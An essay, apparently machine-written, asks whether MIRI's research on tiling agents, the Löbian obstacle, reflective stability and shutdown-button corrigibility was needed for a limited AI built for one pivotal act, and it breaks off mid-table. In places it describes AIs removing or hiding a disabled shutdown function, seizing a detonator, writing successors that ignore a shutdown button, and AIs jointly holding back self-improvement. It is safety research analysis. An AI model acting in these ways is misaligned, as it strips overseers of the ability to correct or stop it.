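# Did a limited AI built for one pivotal act need solutions to logical uncertainty and reflective stability?

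## The limited first system and the research meant to prepare for it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000. From about 2013 its researchers concentrated on mathematical theory that they came to call agent foundations. The theory concerns how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and trust itself when it is part of the world it reasons about and cannot work out every consequence of what it knows. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to learn and plan across most domains, as people can. In the same years, MIRI's leaders settled on the view that the first AGI should complete a bounded job that removes the danger from later AI systems, and leave the long-run future for people to decide.

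The theory may not fit the plan, because much of the theory is about agents that rewrite themselves, design smarter successors or pursue goals indefinitely, and a system built for one job might do none of this. So for each problem, one can ask whether such a system needed the theory and, if it did, whether the machine itself or its designers needed it.

### Pivotal acts

MIRI calls the bounded job a pivotal act. Yudkowsky defined the term in 2015 on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that holds much of MIRI's thinking from those years. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes his definition, which covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He called "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people will want to stretch but should not.

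Two of his examples show what counts as pivotal. In the first, an AI can output only machine-checked proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. It would advance mathematics, which is of some use to alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend). But this isn't pivotal, because it would be one contribution among many and the race to build dangerous AI would go on as before. In the second, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed, so they could do centuries of alignment work while a few weeks passed outside. This counts as pivotal, even though it settles nothing by itself, because it changes what the outcome depends on.

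Later use of the term, which spread when MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, is narrower. In the first conversation, from that September, Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a period of three months to two years in which only a few actors would have AGI. After that, Yudkowsky argued, too many actors would have code that would destroy the world once somebody turned up its intelligence. He thought someone therefore had to use AGI during that period to prevent this, and he wanted the least dangerous and most easily aligned act that would do so. His usual example was to build self-replicating nanomachines and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He used it to illustrate roughly how much power the task would take, but did not propose doing it. He said the act he had in mind, which he did not name, was easier to align.

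Gaining a few years is not enough to make an act pivotal. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to stretching the term that far, though one reader replied that a delay can qualify if somebody also has a plan for using the extra years to reach a lasting solution. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity should make a large change of course but opposes relying on one act by one agent for all of it. Whether MIRI's research suited the plan can be assessed without settling whether the plan is wise.

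In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal feat of superhuman engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He said he was not asking for provable alignment, exact agreement with human values, or certainty. That he did not require proof matters for the theory because some of it began from the question of what an agent could prove about its successors.

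Yudkowsky held that no pivotal act is so weak that its weakness makes it safe. The system must do things people cannot do, such as designing working nanotechnology. A system with that ability could also kill everyone, and its builders have to get it right on their first try at that level. "Limited" therefore describes the system's job and the range of subjects it thinks about, not how capable it is.

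### From Friendly AI to the task AGI

MIRI's earlier aim was to build a Friendly AI, a system that would improve itself to superintelligence, keep benevolent goals throughout, and then act on them without waiting for orders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "Sovereign" for an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. Yudkowsky intended the Friendly AI to pursue "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

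Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, describes building such a system as MIRI's plan circa 2013. According to a passage from around that time, which Dai includes as evidence, Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI itself, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating the Friendly AI. One long-standing associate of MIRI's researchers instead recalled a decade of conversations in which the plan was to make technical progress, build up a research field and improve the judgment of the people who would make the decisions.

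The date of the change is also uncertain. Participants in the discussion of Dai's post put it between 2014 and 2016. One of them believed there was an intentional switch, around 2016, to designing "a corrigible minimal-Science-And-Engineering-AI to stabilize the world". (A corrigible AI does not resist when its operators correct it or shut it down.) The firmest evidence is from March 2016, when Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that MIRI and related organizations had "recently become more interested" in sponsoring work on such systems. Dai believes the main reason for the change was new evidence of how hard alignment is.

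Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines the new target as an AGI that follows a series of orders from people, each limited enough to be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. If the system always prefers the result it could get with more effort, the task has no end and the advantage disappears. Yudkowsky's example is an AGI that one can safely tell to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It must not fill the universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything else pink in case some of it is a car, or use poisonous paint because it is cheaper. If the operators press the abort button, the AI and any nanomachines it was building must stop.

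Arbital gives several reasons to expect a limited AI to be easier to build than a Sovereign. The limited AI can ask its users when an order is ambiguous. It needs only enough power for its task, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. It is also probably simpler to convey what "cure cancer" means, including that the patients must survive, than to convey all of human value. The entry describes the improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

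Yudkowsky was not sure how much easier a task AGI would be to build than a Sovereign. In an exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano under the same entry, he gave better than even odds that a Sovereign is much harder. But he thought there was some chance that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all, and in things like reflective stability. In that case, he wrote, going from a task AGI to a Sovereign would add only about one percent to the difficulty. A goal, limit or decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent able to change itself would choose to keep it.

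In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky gave the principle for limiting a system as "don't run the search", as opposed to running it and making sure that it returns the right answer. In his conversation with Ngo, he guessed that 98 percent of the first workable solution would be not thinking about subjects that the job does not need and that are close to dangerous inventions. The other two percent would be thinking about one dangerous subject without devising a plan that kills people. When Ngo proposed that the AI's job should be to speed up alignment research, Yudkowsky answered that this would involve more dangerous subjects than nanotechnology, since the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

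MIRI (2017) gave the fullest statement of the strategy in December 2017, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. Such a future would need a stable period in which people can think without hurry. Reaching it would require ending the "acute risk period" with some new technology, which MIRI expected task-directed AGI systems to develop. Developers would therefore have to build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities needed for this task. They would also have to understand which problems each part of the system is solving, and allow only modifications that preserve this understanding. The last step, where MIRI placed its own research, was to steer the field early on toward kinds of AGI that people can understand and align.

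In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger later corrected two misreadings. The list described how a good outcome would most probably come about, not a plan for MIRI to build an AGI. "Minimal" referred to the system's capabilities, not to the effort spent on safety. He wrote that a good design should work, or fail safely, even if the system turns out much smarter than its builders intended. A reader replied that MIRI had never explained why it gave up the idea of starting with a Sovereign. MIRI has since put policy ahead of research, as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes.

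Yudkowsky still advised people to think about Sovereigns first, list every problem that comes up, and only then turn to task AGIs and see which problems become easier. He feared that people who started with task AGIs would stop listing problems too soon. So a problem's presence on the list is not by itself evidence that a task AGI faces it, and one still has to check against a particular design.

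The design in Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* would shorten the list most. Its builders assemble it from algorithms that people understand and get its power from, for instance, a very large computing cluster. They constantly monitor its processes and the problems it is working on, and they do not let it modify itself to any great extent. If such a system could solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, huge classes of problems, including reflective stability, would become much simpler. MIRI nevertheless did not confine its research to this case. Nobody knew whether a project that gave up self-improvement could reach the necessary ability before one that did not. Builders who intend to make such a system might also fail to get one. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they made calculators to do arithmetic outside their heads because they do not always think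 the way they want to. An AI that cannot edit its own code might do something similar with whatever it finds in its environment, and constant supervision might miss some cases. The entry therefore still counts reflective stability as plausibly worth studying, so that the system does not think in a way too far from how it would prefer to think. Christiano doubted that non-self-improving AI was a real category, because AI development already relies on powerful software tools and he saw no meaningful line between "self-modification" and AI systems doing AI design.

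### The 2014 research agenda

Most of the documents about task AGI are later than the research program that was supposed to serve it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out six topics, the same six as in a first version under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Four of them make up what MIRI called highly reliable agent design (HRAD):

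- Realistic world-models: how an agent should learn, and pursue goals, in a world that contains it and computes it. The standard theory of induction puts the agent outside its environment, with only a channel of observations between them.
- Decision theory: what makes an action the best one available, given that the agent is a program that will in fact take only one of them. The awkward cases involve other agents that copy it or predict it.
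- Logical uncertainty: how to reason well about statements that already follow from what one knows but are too costly to work out. A person can know every part of a Rube Goldberg machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can reason reliably about an agent smarter than itself, whose particular actions it cannot predict. The best-known difficulty here is the Löbian obstacle, a result in logic that keeps an agent relying on proof from approving a successor as strong as itself.

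The remaining two topics are error tolerance, which includes corrigibility, and value specification, the problem of getting an AI to learn what people want.

Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that bore specifically on alignment, and that nobody could safely delegate to an AI. They did not choose these topics by asking what a limited system would need most. Reliable agent design received the most space because it raised the largest number of tractable questions. They acknowledged that such early work might prove irrelevant, but thought that making no preparations was the larger risk.

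MIRI's researchers did have a limited system in view, however. They wrote that research should concentrate on whatever people must understand in order to build "a minimal reliable generally intelligent system", because early systems of that kind could take over some of the work of designing smarter and safer AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky rejected a job close to this one as too dangerous for a first system. MIRI used the word "minimal" from 2014 to 2017 and beyond, but the job it intended for the system changed, and with it the skills the system would need. An AI that designs its own successors must constantly reason about smarter agents, which an AI may never do if it engineers nanomachines and avoids every subject it does not need.

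### Four meanings of "required"

Whether a task AGI required solutions to these problems depends on what "required" means. It can mean at least four things.

(a) The system needs the solution as a component. For example, its builders program in a method for handling logical uncertainty, and without that method the system does not work or is not safe.

(b) The designers need the knowledge to restrict the system, though nothing from the theory runs inside it. To forbid an AI from building a successor, they have to know what counts as building one and which limits an agent would find reasons to work around. The calculator example is an argument of this type.

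(c) The theory gives designers a better general understanding of whatever they are building, which makes the project more likely to succeed. No particular component or restriction depends on the theory, so a project could still succeed without it.

The work is contingency research, so its results matter only if the plan for a limited system fails. This could happen, for example, if the system modifies itself, its goals are unbounded, or a rival forces the project to allow self-improvement.

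Different evidence bears on each type of claim. One capable and safe system that lacks the component is enough to refute a claim of type (a). The same system is little evidence about (b) if nobody ever had to hold it to a restriction that it had reasons to evade. Claims of type (c) are the weakest and so the hardest to refute, since a success without the theory may have been luck and a failure with it may have had other causes. Claims of type (d) depend on how probable the contingency is.

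The sources rarely separate the four. Soares and Fallenstein begin their case for studying logical uncertainty by saying that almost all of a smarter-than-human agent's reasoning will be done under such uncertainty, so it is "vitally important" that the agent do it reliably. They then say that this requires researchers to have a better theoretical understanding of such reasoning, but they give no separate argument for that step. An agent might reason reliably under logical uncertainty because its designers trained it to, just as a person can without having heard the term.

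They are more explicit about Vingean reflection, saying that if a system will reach superintelligence by modifying itself, its effects depend entirely on how well the original agent reasoned about the modifications. A Friendly AI of the old kind meets this condition by design, so the need is of type (a). For a system that its builders keep from modifying itself, the same statement supports a claim of type (d), or of type (b) if preventing self-modification proves difficult. By 2017 MIRI was claiming less for its research in general. It hoped to reduce its own confusion about which approaches to AGI lend themselves to alignment, and in time to help developers explain why their systems are safe, which is a need of type (c).

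## Whether a system can trust its successor: tiling agents and Vingean reflection

Vingean reflection is the topic in MIRI's 2014 agenda most closely tied to AI that rewrites itself. An agent that has designed a smarter agent must decide whether to switch it on. It has to judge the design in some abstract way, because if it could work out what the new agent would do in every situation, the new agent would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in their 2013 MIRI paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict a mind smarter than their own.

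People sometimes manage this kind of judgment. Yudkowsky's example in *Vingean reflection* is the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good grounds to believe that it would be trying to win. Soares and Fallenstein describe a harder case by comparing a military drone with an artificial general. Existing methods of program verification could establish that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general has to run a whole war and may come up with strategies that nobody foresaw.

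The usual model of rational choice ignores the difficulty of predicting a smarter agent. It scores each action by the expected value of its consequences, and if the action is building a smarter agent, those consequences include everything that agent will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Fallenstein and Soares's paper *Vingean Reflection*, gives this as the reason for studying agents that rely on formal proof. Such an agent can prove something about all the actions its successor might take without listing them. An agent that approves successors built on its own decision criterion is called a tiling agent, because the criterion can then repeat from one agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

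### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI operates the gates of a reservoir, and its goal, G, is that no water goes over the dam this year. Let T be a formal theory that contains arithmetic and describes the reservoir and the AI's hardware. The AI moves a gate only if it has found a proof in T that doing so leads to G. It has now written a faster version of itself that follows the same rule, and it is considering whether to give that version control of the gates.

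By its own rule, the AI needs a proof in T that the handover leads to G. It does not know what the successor will do in October, but it knows the successor's rule. It can therefore prove:

1. Whatever action b the successor takes, T proves "b leads to G".

What it needs is:

2. Whatever action b the successor takes, b leads to G.

Statement 2 follows only if T's proofs are reliable. Because the AI does all its reasoning inside T, T itself would have to prove, for each statement P of the form "b leads to G", that if T proves P, then P is true.

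Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that T proves "if T proves P, then P" only when T already proves P. If T proved, for every action, "if T proves that this action leads to G, then it does," it would therefore also prove that every action leads to G, even keeping all the gates shut during a flood. T would then be useless for choosing actions. The AI could still approve the handover by proving the result separately for each action the successor will take, but the Vingean principle rules out this case-by-case checking.

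To prove the theorem, assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". With Gödel's technique for letting arithmetic describe its own proofs, we can construct a sentence L that T proves is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence, "if T proves L, then P". And since T can verify its own proofs, it proves "T proves L". From these two it proves P.
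2. T is strong enough to carry out step 1 itself. So T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. Combined with the assumption, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves L, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By step 1, T proves P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then "if T proves P, then P" means that T is consistent. The theorem then shows that if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

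None of this is evidence that the successor's design is flawed, and an engineer who reasons outside T may be able to see that it is flawless. The same problem arises without a new design, since tomorrow's version of an unchanged AI will also act on proofs in T. Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, asks why an agent that lacks this kind of trust should believe that its own continued existence is valuable.

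### Five levels of trust

The simplest way around the obstacle relies on the fact that a theory can prove a weaker theory reliable. The problem, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (a post from March 2013) summarizes it, is that a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems.

T0 is the reservoir AI's original theory. T1 adds to T0, for every statement P, the axiom "if T0 proves P, then P". T2 extends T1 in the same way, and so on up to T5. An AI that reasons in T5 can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T4, because T5's axioms let it infer "b leads to G" from "T4 proves that b leads to G". That successor can approve one that uses T3, and so on down. The fifth rewrite produces an AI that uses T0, which has no such axioms about itself. This AI refuses a sixth rewrite of the same kind, however small or obviously beneficial. If every rewrite doubled the AI's speed,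 it would stop at thirty-two times its original speed. It would also have lost some mathematical ability, since T5 proves that T4 is consistent and T4 cannot.

Its builders could start it at level one thousand. An anonymous reviewer made a similar suggestion in 2016, when the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that was considering a grant to MIRI, had experts assess some of MIRI's papers. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He agreed that finite levels help "in a sense" but thought that they missed the underlying problem. He explained that MIRI's best models of abstract reasoning failed when applied to themselves, and that MIRI was studying the failure to find out what was wrong with the models. It was not picturing real agents that work this way. The reviewer had also proposed a modular design,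 in which an agent improves one part of itself at a time while that part keeps certain weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried this and found that it did not help.

Soares's answer explains why MIRI continued the work, but the reviewer's practical point still applies to a task AGI. A job that ends requires a finite number of rewrites, if any, so even a system that did act on proofs could finish it if its builders gave it enough levels at the start.

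### Endless chains and the procrastination paradox

MIRI wanted a chain with no last step. That takes an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is sound. Such sequences exist, but Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that none of the theories in them is true of the ordinary counting numbers.

The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows how an agent can fail by trusting its successors' proofs. The agent has to make sure that a button gets pressed, and any day will do. Each day it can press the button itself or leave it to the next day's version. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or leave it because it has proved that a later version will press it. Today's agent trusts that proof, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and leaves it alone. Every later version reasons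 the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the trouble as infinite buck-passing. It suggests that an agent that discounts the future, and so prefers an earlier press to a later one, could probably be shown to act well. But discounting also applies to things people may not want to discount. With discounting, a wonderful civilization that lasted long enough and then died out would be almost as good as one that went on indefinitely.

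A task AGI avoids this choice if its task has a deadline. Suppose a button must be pressed by Friday. The version of the agent running on Friday cannot prove that a later version will press it in time, so it presses the button itself. The version running on Thursday can therefore leave the job to Friday's version without error.

Fallenstein also found an endless sequence of true theories, each proving only that the next is consistent, which is weaker than proving it sound. For some goals, consistency is enough. Suppose the reservoir AI is in a toy model where it can calculate everything that happens once the inputs are fixed. If water did go over the dam on some day, T could prove this by a finite calculation. If T had also proved that no water would go over, T would contradict itself. So if T is consistent and proves that no water will go over, none will. The argument works for any goal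 whose failure a finite calculation would reveal, such as "this never happens" or "this is done by Friday". It does not work for "this is done some day", because it is never certain that the agent has failed. In these toy models, then, the bounded goals of a task AGI are among the easy cases, and the hardest cases come from open-ended goals.

Fallenstein's other proposal was model polymorphism, which requires an agent's proofs to hold whatever the agent's level of trust, so that parent and successor can run the same program. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took this toward working software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They gave one of the existing programs that check proofs in HOL, a system of logic, a principle of the form "if P is provable, then P". They did not get around Löb's theorem, because they had to assume a large cardinal, an infinity so great that HOL cannot prove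 it exists. Model polymorphism required an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers noted that the paper did not try the method on any program that updates itself, and that it seemed to lack a working proof checker inside HOL, which such programs would need. Soares accepted this. Kumar was leading the next stage, which was going slowly because HOL needed work. Soares added that building practical AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". MIRI hoped to encourage developers of verification software to make tools that can handle programs that change.

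Notes from a MIRI summer workshop, also titled *Vingean Reflection*, describe the existing solutions as "by no means satisfactory", even though they dealt with both test problems of the time, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Solving those problems had made it harder to see what was wrong with the solutions.

### Whether real systems meet the obstacle

In announcing the 2015 paper, MIRI called it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs, but defended proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Soares and Fallenstein added that people already use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as with autopilot software, and that an AI might do the same before making a risky change to itself. In slides for a talk, Kumar (2017) called proofs about AI premature because nobody could yet specify what to prove. He still thought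 formal methods could already help explain how an agent reasons about more powerful agents.

Replacing proof with probability does not immediately solve the problem. A reasoner that must know its own probabilities exactly still runs into contradiction when it considers a sentence such as "I assign this sentence a probability below one half". Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the obstacles Gödel found carry over to early probabilistic logics. Christiano's 2013 system avoids the contradiction by letting the reasoner know its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small error.

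Christiano nevertheless came to doubt that self-trust was an important safety problem. His entry on Arbital starts with an AI that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. If this AI considers creating another agent, B, it can estimate how good B's existence would be as it would estimate next year's rainfall, without a special theory of successors. The entry argues that the AI will not predictably get this estimate too high or too low, and so will give B the right weight in its plans. He concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to an AI of that level.

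He also thought the example sentence was harmless. If he learns that he gives it a probability of 49 percent, he learns that it is true and changes his mind. In his view, people trust their own reasoning as far as experience has shown it to be right, rather than having an axiom that says it is reliable. They trust a well-informed friend in much the same way, and new evidence can override either kind of trust.

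The most practical part of the dispute is about how many times an AI will modify itself. Defenders of the research had pictured a billion changes. If each has a one in a million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, a billion changes will corrupt them about a thousand times, and it is hard to see how anything short of proof could reduce the risk enough. Christiano answered that "tens" of changes is a better estimate. Ten improvements of 30 percent each make an AI more than thirteen times as efficient, and by then it will have made the original design work obsolete. At the same risk per change, ten changes carry a total risk of about one in a hundred thousand. Developers can also test small improvements in batches and use earlier versions to monitor the new one.

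This reduces how much certainty each step needs, but it assumes that testing would find the dangerous errors. Christiano worries most about errors that change an AI's goals but leave it working almost as before, since the AI may then have a motive to hide them. He judged such errors rare and thought designers could avoid designs in which a small mistake produces one. He gave reasons but no experimental evidence. His opening assumption also fits a Sovereign better than a task AGI. A task AGI need not share all our values, so it might not balance caution against speed as people would want when building a successor. Its operators would have to make that decision.

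Soares and Fallenstein had already conceded much of the argument in MIRI's agenda. They wrote that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors, but they wanted to study successors separately because people make mistakes and this step mattered so much. In his 2016 replies, Soares agreed with a reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoners would probably not have the same trouble with self-reference, and noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. But he rejected the idea that the problem goes away because real systems use rules of thumb. He argued that if the rules approximate something that does not work, they probably will not work well either.

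That is a good reason to ask what a system's rules of thumb approximate, but it does not show that they approximate a prover. A system that judges its own reliability from its track record is using something closer to induction, which Löb's theorem does not rule out. MIRI later pursued this possibility, and its 2016 work on logical induction includes a form of self-trust.

Abram Demski, who worked on these problems at MIRI, has taken the search for tiling results further in this direction. He treats tiling as a general question about trust, asking when one agent will leave a given property in place even though it could change it. By late 2024 he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thought that probabilistic results could be strong enough, and that proving a safety property of the whole system made more sense than requiring a proof before every action.

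The earlier probabilistic work had not met the Vingean principle. MIRI's reflective oracles let agents reason consistently about themselves and each other, but only by assuming that a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. Such an agent can foresee everything its successor will do, so it has no need to trust it. Demski instead wanted to build on logical induction, for which there was one limited tiling result. He hoped to extend this to agents uncertain about their own values and to the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI. He also thought the theory of AI systems trusting their successors could be finished without telling people much about whether to trust an AI. As far as he knew, everyone else who had worked on tiling had stopped, and he thought the results were far from giving developers any non-obvious advice.

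### Systems that never rewrite themselves

A task AGI that doesn't modify its own code is outside the setting in which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed the problem. But it still has to think, and Yudkowsky points out that an agent deciding whether to think for another minute is already doing Vingean reflection. A chess player that examines its own reasoning can't know in advance what it will think during that minute, but it wouldn't take the minute if it expected to spend it working out how to lose.

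The formal obstacle can also arise here. Suppose a system plans to analyze a molecule overnight and make it in the morning if it concludes that the molecule is safe. If the system acted only on proofs, it would need to prove tonight that if it later proves the molecule safe, the molecule is safe. Löb's theorem obstructs that proof, even though nobody has rewritten the system. Real programs do not get stuck this way. Chess programs, for example, decide how long to think by rules that their programmers wrote and tested without having to solve the Löbian obstacle. Every planner relies on its own later conclusions, but that does not make a solution a required component in sense (a).

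Other software raises a more serious problem. A task AGI that builds nanomachines will have to write the programs that control them. If such a program carries out a fixed list of steps, the system or its operators can check what it will do, as they could with the drone. But the system might find it convenient to write a planner that runs the factory and decides for itself what to do when a machine breaks. It would then have built a successor in the sense that matters, even though its own code is unchanged. A rule against self-modification would miss this. The designers need to distinguish programs whose behavior somebody can check from programs whose decisions somebody has to trust. This is a need of type (b). The Vingean principle supplies the distinction, and the designers can draw it without knowing how to get around Löb's theorem.

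The designers may also fail to notice a planner they did not intend to create. In a discussion of Demski's project, a reader who hoped for an AI good enough for a pivotal act suggested keeping the learning procedure fixed while the system it produces becomes very powerful. The reader thought it might be easier to argue that the result would be safe if self-improvement could never change the procedure. Demski was less hopeful, because people who do not know what algorithm a learning process has found cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. His objection is a reason to find out what is inside the system, but tiling theorems do not provide that information.

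The system may also have to deal with powerful machines it did not build. Kumar lists peers as well as successors among the agents an AI might have to rely on without being able to predict. A project can avoid most of this problem by keeping its task AGI away from other AI systems and preventing it from thinking about them, but that might not be possible for a system meant to stop other people's AI.

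The builders of a task AGI have to approve a system that can solve problems they cannot, without knowing what it will do, as Deep Blue's programmers did with far less at stake. Every task AGI project therefore faces the general question behind Vingean reflection, even if the machine never does. The Löbian obstacle, however, arises for an agent that must justify its successor within the same formal theory that the successor uses. Human engineers do not work under that restriction, but they do need good reasons to believe that the system is pursuing the right goal. Thinking about tiling might help them state more exactly what they would have to believe, which is a benefit of type (c).

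The strongest need for a theory of successors is of type (d), in which the project begins with a limited system that is later rewritten many times, by itself or with its help. Most accounts of AI risk assume that any AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that many would decline. His reason, which does not involve Löb's theorem, is that an AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same danger as people who build one, because the new system may have different goals and the power to impose them.

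Salib's example is an AI trained to make paper clips. If it trains a successor and rewards it for the successor's own paper clips, it has created a rival for metal. It might instead connect both systems to the same reward, but a trained AI may not value what its training rewarded. Salib cites a game-playing AI that learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before it opened the last chest. The paper-clip AI may likewise have come to care about bending metal, because that was how it earned its rewards, while its successor may discover that casting is faster and come to care about that. The first AI would then consider the successor a failure, however many paper clips it made. The first AI also has no simple way to copy its real goal into the successor, because the goal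 is spread over billions of numbers that it can't interpret any better than its makers can.

On this argument, whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains certain abilities. If it can improve itself before it can recognize the danger, it will improve for a while and then stop. If it learns to align its successors before it can improve itself, it has no reason to stop. Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognize the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and only later learn to align what it builds. Recognizing the danger should be easier than solving either of the other problems because it seems to be part of solving each. He predicts a pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way", and thinks AI systems could cooperate to maintain it better than people can.

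The argument is weaker for improvements that do not involve training a new mind, such as writing better tools, running more copies of itself or obtaining faster chips. Salib replies that copies with goals about themselves would compete with one another, and that even a large increase in speed might change what an AI wants. He grants that faster hardware carries relatively little risk for the AI. An AI that learned to align its successors would align them with its own goals, which might differ from ours.

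Salib's argument also concerns AI systems that choose for themselves. A task AGI is supposed to follow its operators' instructions, and current models already help their developers build the next ones. If Salib is right, a limited system is less likely to start rewriting itself unasked, but a project under pressure from a rival could still order it to.

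## Whether a system keeps its limits when it can change itself

A task AGI is safe only while its limits last. If it can rewrite itself or build other systems, it may be able to drop its small goal, its obedience to shutdown orders or its avoidance of certain subjects. It would have to want any successor to have the same limits, even if it knew exactly what that successor would do.

### Why goals tend to last and restrictions may not

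Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* uses an example about Gandhi to explain why an agent tends to keep its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and expects that they would if he took it. For the same reason, an AI that cares only about paper clips would refuse a change that made it stop caring about them. But the AI has to understand what the change would do. A less skilled AI might want to keep its goal and still lose it in a botched rewrite of itself.

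A restriction that programmers add alongside the goal has no such protection. Suppose they give the paper-clip AI a function that suspends it when somebody presses a button. The AI still chooses actions by how many paper clips they lead to, and suspension leads to fewer. Arbital's *Utility indifference* concludes that if this AI becomes able to edit its code, it will remove the function, possibly while hiding that the button no longer works. An AI that wanted to be suspended whenever somebody pressed the button would keep the function, or write one if it had none.

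Arbital's *Reflective stability* describes a weakness of small goals. Suppose an AI has to make at least a thousand paper clips, and any plan that will probably achieve this is good enough. One such plan is to build a second AI that makes as many paper clips as it can, since the second AI will almost certainly make the first thousand. The first AI would also accept a successor with its own modest goal, but it has no reason to prefer one. A task AGI could therefore lose the limit on its effort without acting against its goal.

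The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people draw conclusions about shutdown too quickly from cases like the paper-clip AI. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying switched on may help with some of them and conflict with others. That is a fair objection to the claim that almost any AI would resist shutdown. But it means the limits last because the AI cares about them, so somebody has to give it goals of that kind.

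### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to write such a goal for the simplest case, an AI with a button that shuts it down. They meant the button as a small model of the larger problem of building an AI that has no reason to resist correction, and did not expect anyone to attach it to a real AI.

In the model, the AI takes an action, such as writing a program. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, the AI sees which, and it takes a second action. The programmers have a rule, N, that scores how well the AI does its normal job and may contain mistakes. Another rule, S, scores how well it shuts down. They want to combine N and S into a single goal, U, that gives the AI reason to do the following:

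1. Shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. Not try to prevent this.
3. Not try to bring it about.
4. Build other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise do its job as N prescribes.

The obvious combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. But the AI will then steer toward whichever case it expects to score higher. If shutdown scores too low, the AI will put effort into keeping people away from the button. If shutdown scores too high, the AI will press the button itself or behave badly enough that people press it.

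Armstrong had already proposed a way to balance the two. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would simply try to take control of the explosives or the person, so he wanted to make it indifferent. Soares and his coauthors used a version of this idea. For each first action a, they add a correction f(a) to the shutdown score:

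- If nobody presses the button, U = N.
- If somebody presses it, U = S + f(a).
- f(a) = (the N the AI expects if nobody presses the button) − (the S it expects if somebody does), both given action a.

The correction adds the score the AI would have got by carrying on and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The AI therefore expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed, and it will not give up any amount of N to change the chance of a press. After a press, it can no longer affect f(a), because it has already taken action a. It can only improve S, so it shuts down, which meets condition 1. The correction also meets condition 5, at least in theory, because until the button is pressed the AI acts exactly like one that maximizes N and is sure that nobody will ever press it.

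An AI that acts as if nobody will press the button fails condition 4. Suppose the AI is writing a program to run a factory that makes nanomachines. It could write a careful program that checks the button before every step, or a fast one that skips the check and does the job slightly better but keeps the factory running after a press. Suppose also that the chance of a press is 10 percent with either program.

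| | Careful program | Fast program |
|---|---|---|
| N if nobody presses the button | 100 | 101 |
| S if somebody presses it | 50 | −1,000 |
| Correction f(a) | 50 | 1,101 |
| S + f(a) | 100 | 101 |

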